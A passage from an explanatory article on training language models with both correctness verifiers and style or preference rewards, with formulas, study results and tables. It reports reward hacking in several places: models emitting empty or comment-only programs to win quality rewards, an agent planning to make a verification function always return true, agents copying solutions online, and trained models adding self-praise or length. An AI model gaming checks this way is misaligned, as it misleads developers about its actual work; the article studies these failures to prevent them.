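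Specific feedback had a larger effect. In one method, the model revised its code in response to warnings from analysis programs and kept a revision only if it passed the example tests and had fewer warnings. This removed over 60% of the maintainability issues, but scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, fell by 5 to 10 points on three of the four models. The example tests evidently didn't cover everything that the revisions broke. But on contests held after the models' training, the method made no significant difference. Kadam suggests that the models may have seen HumanEval+ before, or that scores near the maximum had more room to fall than to rise.

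Zhong and colleagues also asked which qualities predict people's preferences in code. They compared their results with model ratings based on over 800,000 coding votes on LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. The predictor was a weighted average,

$$\alpha\cdot\text{instruction following}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{pass rate}.$$

For everyday tasks, a 40% weight on instruction following best predicted the ratings, and a 70% weight best predicted the models' order. Both mixtures did better than either measure alone. For contest problems, the pass rate was the better single predictor. These are correlations across at most 31 models, so they don't show that making a particular program more compliant would get it more votes.

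### Training for code quality

Developers who reward a model for code quality also need to check that the code works. Kadam's review describes REAL, a training method that uses program analysis to reward secure and maintainable code. Its developers found that when they rewarded quality alone, the model produced empty programs or only comments, which got excellent scores because they contained no bugs for the analysis to find.

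Kadam also trained two of Google's open Gemma 4 models for both function and quality. DPO used pairs of programs that both passed the tests, and trained the model to prefer the one with fewer warnings. Reinforcement learning rewarded programs that passed the tests and had no warnings. For the results in the table, every model wrote four programs per problem, and the same automatic procedure selected one.

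| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's rating (1 to 5) | HumanEval+ | New contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.2 | 4.48 | 94.0 | 29.1 |
| with DPO | 15.1 | 4.51 | 85.5 | 28.0 |
| with RL | 12.9 | 4.51 | 88.3 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 20.7 | 4.27 | 86.4 | 24.1 |
| with DPO | 16.7 | 4.19 | 90.5 | 22.9 |
| with RL | 14.0 | 4.44 | 92.9 | 22.8 |

Reinforcement learning cut the number of issues by about a third, but the judge's ratings clearly improved for only one of the two models, and human ratings did not change significantly. The models had mostly learned to satisfy the analysis program. HumanEval+ scores fell for one model and rose for the other, while results on new contests changed by less than the margin of error of about 6 points. No run rewarded passing tests alone, so the experiment can't show how much of any change came from the reward for quality.

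Rewarding good working habits may improve correctness more than rewarding tidy code. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a judge model choose between possible next steps for an agent repairing software. The judge favoured steps that reproduced the bug, yielded new information or avoided careless errors. The researchers kept only attempts that ended in passing tests and fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 of them. This model solved more of SWE-bench Verified than one trained on attempts selected by tests alone. But the judge had access to the correct patch, so some of the gain may have come from that information.

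### When a reviewer adds information

Consider only patches that pass the tests, and let $p$ be the share that are truly correct. If a reviewer accepts a share $h$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted patches that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,h}{p\,h+(1-p)\,f}.$$

Among patches that pass the tests, review raises the share that are correct only if reviewers accept correct patches at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 passing patches are correct. A reviewer who accepts 70% of the correct patches and 20% of the wrong ones approves 60, of which 56, or 93%, are correct. A reviewer who looks only at style might accept 60% of each. In that case, 80% of the accepted patches are correct, the same share as before review, and the reviewer has rejected 32 correct ones.

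Reading the code helps most with special-casing. If a function should return the $n$th prime number and the tests try only the first five, a program that stores those five answers will pass, but a reviewer would see the problem at once. Kadam cites an agent in a large training run that planned to make a verification function always return "true", which is just as easy to spot in the code. Reading the code may not reveal copying, because a copied solution can look perfectly good. In METR's 2025 study, some agents found the human solution online, and METR had to check records of their work to exclude those runs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, the benchmark gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution.

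Code can also pass functional tests and still be insecure. On SusVibes, a set of tasks from real projects, the leading models that Kadam tested had pass rates 38 to 44 percentage points higher on functional tests than on security tests. Reviewers could add a lot of information about correctness here if they know how to look for vulnerabilities, but none if they check only naming and layout.

Readable code can help reviewers judge whether a program is correct. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators approved a faulty program partly because its code was too hard to follow. A preference for clear code could therefore make later reviews more accurate, even if clarity is weak evidence that a particular patch works. The preference conflicts with correctness when a style rule forces the model to rewrite working code, or when a reward scores neat code that fails above messy code that works.

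## Training for both objectives at once

The way a developer combines the scores for correctness and style determines whether neat code that fails can outscore messy code that works. The simplest way is to add them. Suppose a verifier gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and a reward model rates style in standard deviations above or below the average of the answers to the same prompt. A correct but dull answer might get 1 for correctness and −1 for style, while a wrong but polished one gets 0 and +2. The wrong answer then totals 2 and the correct one 0, so training makes the wrong answer more probable.

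### Adding the scores

Giving correctness more weight helps only up to a point. Let $w$ be the weight on the verifier's score, $1-w$ the weight on style, and $D$ the wrong answer's lead in style. The correct answer wins if

$$w>\frac{D}{1+D}.$$

Here $D=3$, so correctness needs more than 75% of the weight. With $D=10$ it would need more than 91%. If the style score has no upper limit, no fixed weight is safe, and training tends to widen the gap because it searches for answers with ever higher scores.

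Even a modest bonus can change most of a model's answers. Bhaskar and colleagues deliberately put a flaw in their reward, adding half a standard deviation whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely". At the start, the word appeared in 3% of answers from the version of their Llama model that answers directly and 1% from the version that reasons first. After 100 training steps, it appeared in 95% and 96%. The share rose sooner in the reasoning version, reaching 96% by step 70, when the other version was at 19%.

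The weights also mean little if the two scores have different scales. When GRPO normalizes a sum of scores within a group, the score that varies more dominates. Suppose both scores have the same weight and half the answers in a group are right, so the verifier's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that the raw reward-model scores reflect style, are unrelated to correctness, and have a standard deviation of 5. The sum then has a standard deviation of about 5.02. Being right raises an answer's normalized reward by only 0.2, while scoring one standard deviation higher on style raises it by 1.0, five times as much.

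The remedy is to normalize each score separately before adding them:

$$A_i=w_v\,\frac{v_i-\bar v}{\mathrm{sd}(v)}+w_s\,\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\mathrm{sd}(s)},$$

where $v_i$ and $s_i$ are the verifier's and the reward model's scores for answer $i$, and the bars denote group averages. In the same group, being right is now worth 2 and a standard deviation of style is worth 1, whatever units the reward model uses.

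Normalizing the two rewards separately puts them on the same scale but doesn't remove the trade-off. With equal weights, the correct, dull answer gets +1 for correctness and −1 for style, for a total of 0. The wrong, polished one gets −1 and +2, for a total of 1, so it still scores higher. And if every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, the correctness term is zero and training reinforces answers based on style alone.

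### Rewarding style only in answers that pass

A gate makes the style reward conditional on passing the check. Wang and colleagues used one when they trained their Nemotron-Cascade models to follow instructions:

$$r_i=\begin{cases}1+\sigma(\hat s_i) & \text{if answer } i \text{ passes},\\ 0 & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat s_i$ is the reward model's score after normalization within the group, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Every passing answer gets a reward between 1 and 2, and every failing answer gets 0. The correct, dull answer now gets 1.27, while the wrong, polished one gets 0.

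They added the gate to protect subjective quality. Their verifier checked only constraints such as a word limit, so a badly written summary could get the full reward just by being short enough. In early experiments, training on that verifier alone had lowered scores on preference benchmarks. They used the gated reward for the two dedicated reasoning models. For the unified model, they used the verifier alone but trained only on answers without written-out reasoning.

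| Model and reward | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, gated | 45.5 → 83.3 | 89.9 → 86.3 |
| 14B, gated | 56.2 → 81.3 | 93.1 → 90.2 |
| 8B unified, verifier alone | 50.1 → 90.4 | 90.1 → 88.0 |

The Arena-Hard score fell by about 3 points even with the gate, and by only 2 in the model trained without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to exploit the verifier with low-quality answers when it answers directly. The gate is therefore one way to limit the drop, but it may not be the best.

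If the verifier makes no mistakes, the gate ensures that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, so reward and correctness have positive covariance in any group that contains both. The guarantee is weaker for general ways of answering, because a model often can't tell in advance which of its answers will pass. If a way of answering passes with probability $p$ and gets an average style term of $b$ when it does, its expected reward is $p(1+b)$. A plain approach that passes 90% of the time with $b=0.3$ has an expected reward of 1.17. An elaborate one that passes 75% of the time with $b=0.7$ has an expected reward of 1.28, so training favours the less accurate approach. If the developer multiplied the style term by 0.1, the plain approach would have the higher expected reward, at 0.93 compared with 0.80.

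### Separate ranges for right and wrong answers

A gate has no use for the reward model when every answer fails, since all of them earn 0. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, describe a method called HERO that also ranks the failures. It sorts the answers by the verifier's verdict and rescales the reward-model scores within each set, so that $m_i$ runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The reward is then

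$$r_i=\begin{cases}1-\delta+2\delta\,m_i & \text{if answer } i \text{ passes},\\ -\delta+2\delta\,m_i & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

HERO sets $\delta=0.05$ for problems with easily checked answers, so right answers earn between 0.95 and 1.05 and wrong ones between −0.05 and 0.05. The style term is small enough that the elaborate habit in the last example would earn the lower reward. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward-model scores vary widely.

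Tao and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on its own correct answers, then trained it on 2,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on four tests with easily checked answers, and accuracy on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check.

| Reward | Four easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 50.8 |
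| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sums | 55.9 to 58.7 | 60.2 to 61.4 |
| HERO, all prompts weighted equally | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The three weighted sums, which gave the verifier 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight, did about as well as the verifier alone or slightly worse. Ranking the answers the verifier rejected mattered most. When only those answers received graded rewards, the score on HardVerify-Math rose from 62.2% to 68.4%. Some of them were probably correct, because rule-based checkers miss many correct answers written in unusual formats. On a sample of 750 answers to these problems, one common checker recognized only 38.6% of the correct ones, and a better checker recognized 68.4%.

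The large gain on HardVerify-Math did not carry over to a second model. OctoThinker-8B, a weaker starting model, scored 28.4% with HERO and 31.6% with the verifier alone, although HERO still led by 2.5 points on the easily checked tests. The experiment also provides little evidence about optimizing subjective quality, because its reward model specializes in mathematical solutions. HERO therefore combined two estimates of correctness, one strict and one graded. A reward model for tone or warmth would give less information about which of several wrong solutions is closest to being right, yet it would be the only training signal on prompts where every answer fails.

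The verifier also prevented a collapse in accuracy. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. But accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and later to almost zero. With easily checked problems, training on the same reward model steadily raised accuracy to about 80%.

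### Mixing prompts

Most chat requests have no reference answer, so a gate can't cover them. Developers can instead train on a mixture of prompt types and give each type its own reward. This makes the scale problem easier for GRPO, which normalizes rewards within each prompt and so never adds a verifier's score to a reward model's. Algorithms that normalize over a whole batch still need comparable scales. Yin and colleagues, who used PPO, divided the reward model's scores by 20 for this reason.

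Their mixed runs used half mathematics prompts and half chat prompts, with the same total number of prompts as their other runs on Qwen3-4B-Base. The two-stage runs in the table trained on one kind of prompt and then the other, so they had twice as much training.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
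| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mixed, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed, verifier for mathematics | 81.0 | 14.1 | 59.6 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 59.9 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 57.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Both mixtures kept the gains in mathematics and most of the gains in chat. The verifier's small advantage in mathematics disappeared when a second run of the mixture with one reward model reached 80.6% on MATH500 and 14.4% on the AIME. In both comparisons, the mixture with the verifier scored 3 points higher on MBPP and 6 to 7.5 points lower on AlpacaEval. Part of the drop on AlpacaEval could come from dividing the chat scores by 20, which changes how strongly chat prompts influence the shared parameters.

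Chat training alone had already improved this model's mathematics, so mixing had little damage to prevent. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, and used an online form of DPO, in which the model wrote new answers throughout training. Each preference pair for mathematics contained a right and a wrong answer according to a verifier, while each pair for chat contained the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

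| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Both at once | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

Chat training alone lowered this model's MATH500 score by 12.4 points. Training on chat and mathematics together, with a verifier for the mathematics, raised it by 9.9 points, close to the gain from mathematics alone. Chat scores also rose slightly more than with chat training alone. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the verifier helped chat scores because both chat benchmarks include mathematics and programming questions.

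The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why chat training helped one model and harmed the other. Lanchantin and colleagues used an older reward model and report that answers grew longer as the trained model exploited the reward model's bias toward length. Their starting model also already had skills that training could erode. But Yin and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was also post-trained, and its MATH500 score did not fall, so the starting model can't be the whole explanation.

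Bhaskar and colleagues alternated batches of chat and mathematics prompts in roughly equal numbers, starting from their fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B that reasons first. These are the results after 120 steps, with scores on WildBench, a test based on real user requests, running from −100 to 100:

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
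| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Alternating | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

The mixture produced nearly all of the gain in mathematics and most of the gain on WildBench, but only about 40% of the gain on AlpacaEval. Since each skill had only half the steps, the shortfall may reflect less chat training. A run of 240 alternating steps would show whether the two objectives were competing.

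DeepSeek-R1 is an example at a much larger scale. Its final stage of reinforcement learning mixed rule-based and preference rewards. During that stage, its score on AlpacaEval, which measures subjective quality, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its score on the AIME math exam went from 78.1 to 79.8, a change of half a problem. Math performance perhaps held up because the developers added preference rewards only near the end.

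### Which objective to train first

When training happens in stages, the last stage makes the final changes to the shared parameters, and its effect on the skill trained earlier varies. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, chat training after mathematics training erased the gain in mathematics and left the model 14 points below its starting score. When mathematics training came second, the model recovered its mathematics performance and its AlpacaEval score rose by another 9 points. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the chat stage used 100,000 samples when it came second but only 1,000 prompts when it came first.

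In Yin and colleagues' runs, mathematics performance was preserved whether chat training came before or after mathematics training. Ending with chat gave a MATH500 score 2.8 points higher, only slightly more than the variation between random seeds. The order had a clearer effect on AlpacaEval. Training on mathematics with a verifier after chat lowered the score from 61.2% to 52.2%, but using a verifier with questions from several subjects lowered it only to 60.4%. Narrow prompts may therefore do more damage in a late stage than the verifier itself.

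NVIDIA changed the order of its training stages between two generations of models. In the first generation, Wang and colleagues put RLHF before all the stages with verifiers. They had earlier tried training on mathematics and code first, but mathematics training started from a higher score and needed fewer steps when it followed RLHF. When they moved instruction following ahead of RLHF in the unified model, the results were much worse.

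Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, train a model that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. They put instruction following first and RLHF later, but before the last stages on code. They give two reasons for the new order. First, training on strict instructions can harm subjective quality, and a later RLHF stage can repair this, while their new form of RLHF hardly affects instruction following. Second, the early instruction-following stage produces a model that can later serve as a teacher.

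The scores support the claim that later training did little damage. The model scored 83.1% on IFBench after the instruction-following stage and 82.9% at the end of training. It is less clear why RLHF was safer this time, because several things changed at once. The new reward model is a large language model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them, which may make it better at noticing a broken constraint. But the RLHF stage also lasted about 30 steps, compared with about 800 in the first generation, and it added a KL penalty to limit drift. Both of these changes would reduce damage with any reward model.

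Yang and colleagues also found that including direct answers in RLHF slightly improved preference scores but weakened instruction following so much that the model could not fully recover. They conclude that no training order is best for every model, and that developers should look for the one that interferes least with the skills they care about most.

### Recovering lost skills from earlier versions

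Careful ordering still left some losses in Nemotron-Cascade 2, so Yang and colleagues added a stage called on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model then assesses every token of it. With $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $c_t$ for the prompt and text before it, the training signal is

$$a_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid c_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid c_t).$$

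If the student gave a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the signal is +1.4 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 1%, the signal is −2.3 and the token becomes less likely.

The teachers were checkpoints from the same training process, each chosen for a different skill. The checkpoint from just after supervised fine-tuning taught mathematics, one with RLHF taught subjective quality, and the one from the previous stage taught instruction following and other tasks. The kind of prompt determined which teacher the student learned from. Training from teachers also avoids the problem of scale, because every teacher's signal is a difference in log-probability.

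| Method | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

These are scores on the two parts of Arena-Hard v2, a newer version of the benchmark. Distillation was faster partly because it gives separate feedback on every token, while RLHF gives one score for a whole answer. However, the number of distillation steps leaves out the earlier training of the RLHF teacher. In a separate run on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, back to the teacher's level. GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps, which is lower by less than one problem.

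Averaging the weights of two checkpoints also combines separately trained skills, and needs no further training. Distillation gives the developer more control over which teacher each skill comes from, but the student learns from only one teacher at a time, so it has trouble with requests that need skills from two. For example, a worried parent who asks about a child's medicine dose needs both a correct number and a considerate answer. Two models can also divide the work on such a request, as the solver and translator do.

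### Rubrics and judges with access to the facts

A rubric splits quality into separate criteria, and a judge model decides which of them an answer meets. If $z_k$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight, the usual reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

This is also a sum, so it can fail in the same way. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for a correct result and 1 point each for six qualities such as clear structure and a friendly tone. A wrong answer with all six qualities gets 6 out of 10, while a correct answer with only one gets 5. Making correctness a requirement turns the rubric into a gate, like FrontierCode's blockers.

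Poorly chosen rubric criteria can also reward the wrong behavior. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a rubric for social harmony can reward a model for leaving a user's mistake uncorrected. Vague criteria, such as whether an answer is thorough, can encourage a model to call its answers thorough without making them so. Bhaskar and colleagues saw this with an ordinary reward model. After training, the share of answers containing self-praise, such as a description of the response as "comprehensive", rose by 22 percentage points in the model that reasons first and 11 in the one that answers directly. Closing offers to continue the conversation rose by 23 and 18 points, respectively. A judge model that works through a rubric could also reward these phrases.

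Giving the judge the reference answer reduces this risk. Tao and colleagues tried replacing the rule-based program with each of two language-model judges. On the four easily checked tests, the results were almost the same: 58.1% and 58.6% with the judges, and 58.3% with the program. On HardVerify-Math, the better judge reached 68.0%, compared with 61.0% for the program. A judge given the reference answer is therefore most useful where correct answers can take many forms.

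Judges can also replace tests that nobody can run. Most of the software repair tasks in Yang and colleagues' training data had no working environment for executing code, so OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B rated the repairs. The share of SWE-bench Verified issues that the trained model solved rose from 41.9% to 44.3% with a fixed repair procedure, and from 49.8% to 50.8% when it worked as an agent with tools. The gains are small, but these scores came from running tests, so the judge's ratings must have carried some information about whether the code worked.

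Developers can measure that information during training by comparing a judge with a verifier on prompts that have known answers. Tao and colleagues did this for their mathematics reward model, using the answers from a single training step. For each problem, they calculated how often a right answer outscored a wrong one. The median was 92% and the average 79%, but for 13.7% of the problems the reward model did little better than chance. Repeating the measurement as the language model changes would reveal whether the reward model had stopped tracking correctness. A test on the original model's answers can miss this. Developers could then retrain the reward model on the same labelled answers, much as Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier on each new round of solutions.
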